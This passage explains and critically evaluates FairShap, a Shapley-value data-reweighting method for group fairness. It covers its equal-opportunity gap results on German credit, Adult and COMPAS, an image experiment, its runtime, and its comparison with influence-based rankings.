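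A group's true positive rate is the average probability of a correct prediction among its members with positive outcomes. Shapley values are linear, so averaging $\Phi_{i,j}$ over those people gives record $i$'s value for that rate, and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the record's value for the equal opportunity gap. The same calculation over people with negative outcomes gives values for false positive rates. The paper doesn't use demographic parity, but the $\Phi_{i,j}$ could also be combined to give values for it.

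FairShap also has a version for equalized odds, which averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates. Gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 cancel in this average, so it can be zero even when the error rates differ.

The method turns values into training weights by shifting them so that the lowest is zero, then scaling them to average 1. Doubling every value doesn't change the weights, so a dataset with a small gap can get as strong a correction as one with a large gap. The setting $\alpha$ softens the correction by blending these weights with equal weights.

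### FairShap's results and cost

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver trained gradient-boosted classifiers, which combine many small decision trees, on 50 random splits of each dataset. They compared FairShap with Li and Liu's influence weights and with group reweighting, which gives each combination of group and label a single weight so that group and label become statistically independent. These are the equal opportunity gaps on test data:

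| Dataset and groups | No weights | Influence weights | Group reweighting | FairShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| German credit, age | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Adult, sex | 0.451 | 0.159 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Adult, race | 0.164 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.184 | 0.165 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

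FairShap greatly reduced every gap, but group reweighting did almost as well on Adult and COMPAS. This may be because FairShap largely corrects the balance of groups and labels, which doesn't require valuing individual records. On German credit, for example, its equalized odds version gave higher values to women than to men among people with good credit, and to men than to women among those with bad credit.

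Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points on Adult and COMPAS. The success on German credit is less impressive. With age as the protected attribute, the FairShap model had an accuracy of 68.5% and a macro-F1 of 0.37. Macro-F1 averages a score for each class, so it is lower for models that neglect one class. Approving everyone would give an accuracy of 70%, a macro-F1 of 0.41 and no gap.

An image experiment used FairShap to reweight photographs from the LFWA dataset for sex classification, with the more balanced FairFace as the reference set. Reweighting reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 0.26 to 0.03 and raised overall accuracy from 77% to 80%. Accuracy rose from 64% to 78% for women but fell from 90% to 81% for men. The paper reports 17,349 images in the reference set and only 9,525 in the LFWA training set, although it presents the experiment as using a small fair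 dataset to correct a large biased one. A model trained on FairFace itself reached 91% accuracy with a gap of 0.007.

FairShap is fast because it computes its values without training a model. On a laptop processor, it took about a millisecond for German credit, 0.06 seconds for COMPAS, 13 seconds for Adult, and 48 seconds for 100,000 records with 18 features. The work for each reference person grows only slightly faster than the number of training records, but the total work also increases with the number of reference people.

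When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver shrank the reference set, the results stayed about the same on average but varied more between runs. An average over many splits can therefore look good while any one set of weights is unreliable.

### Shapley and influence rankings compared on fairness

FairShap beat influence weighting on all six tasks, but the comparison is weak evidence about the two rankings. On German credit, influence weighting gave the same results as no weighting on every reported measure, so the weights apparently had no effect. The classifiers tested were boosted trees, which have no differentiable parameters, so the influence scores must have come from a different kind of model. The settings came from Li and Liu's experiments and were not tuned for these classifiers.

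In a second experiment, which tested the order of the ranking more directly, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver removed the records ranked most harmful to fairness in steps of 0.5%, up to 15%, and retrained after each step. They trained 45,000 models across all the methods, datasets and splits. Removing about 5% of COMPAS or 10% of German credit by FairShap's ranking substantially improved fairness. Influence scores did well on Adult but poorly on COMPAS and German credit.

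This favours FairShap for removing data, at least with boosted trees, but the paper gives no rank correlation between the two orderings. Bhatt and colleagues compared influence with Shapley values only for loss. On their synthetic data, the top five points by each method came from the same small area.

A low correlation between FairShap values and influence scores on fairness wouldn't show that the influence scores were wrong. FairShap averages a record's effect on a nearest-neighbour model over training sets of every size, while an influence score estimates the record's effect on the fitted model with its current training set. Retraining the fitted model with and without the records would show which ranking better predicts their effect.
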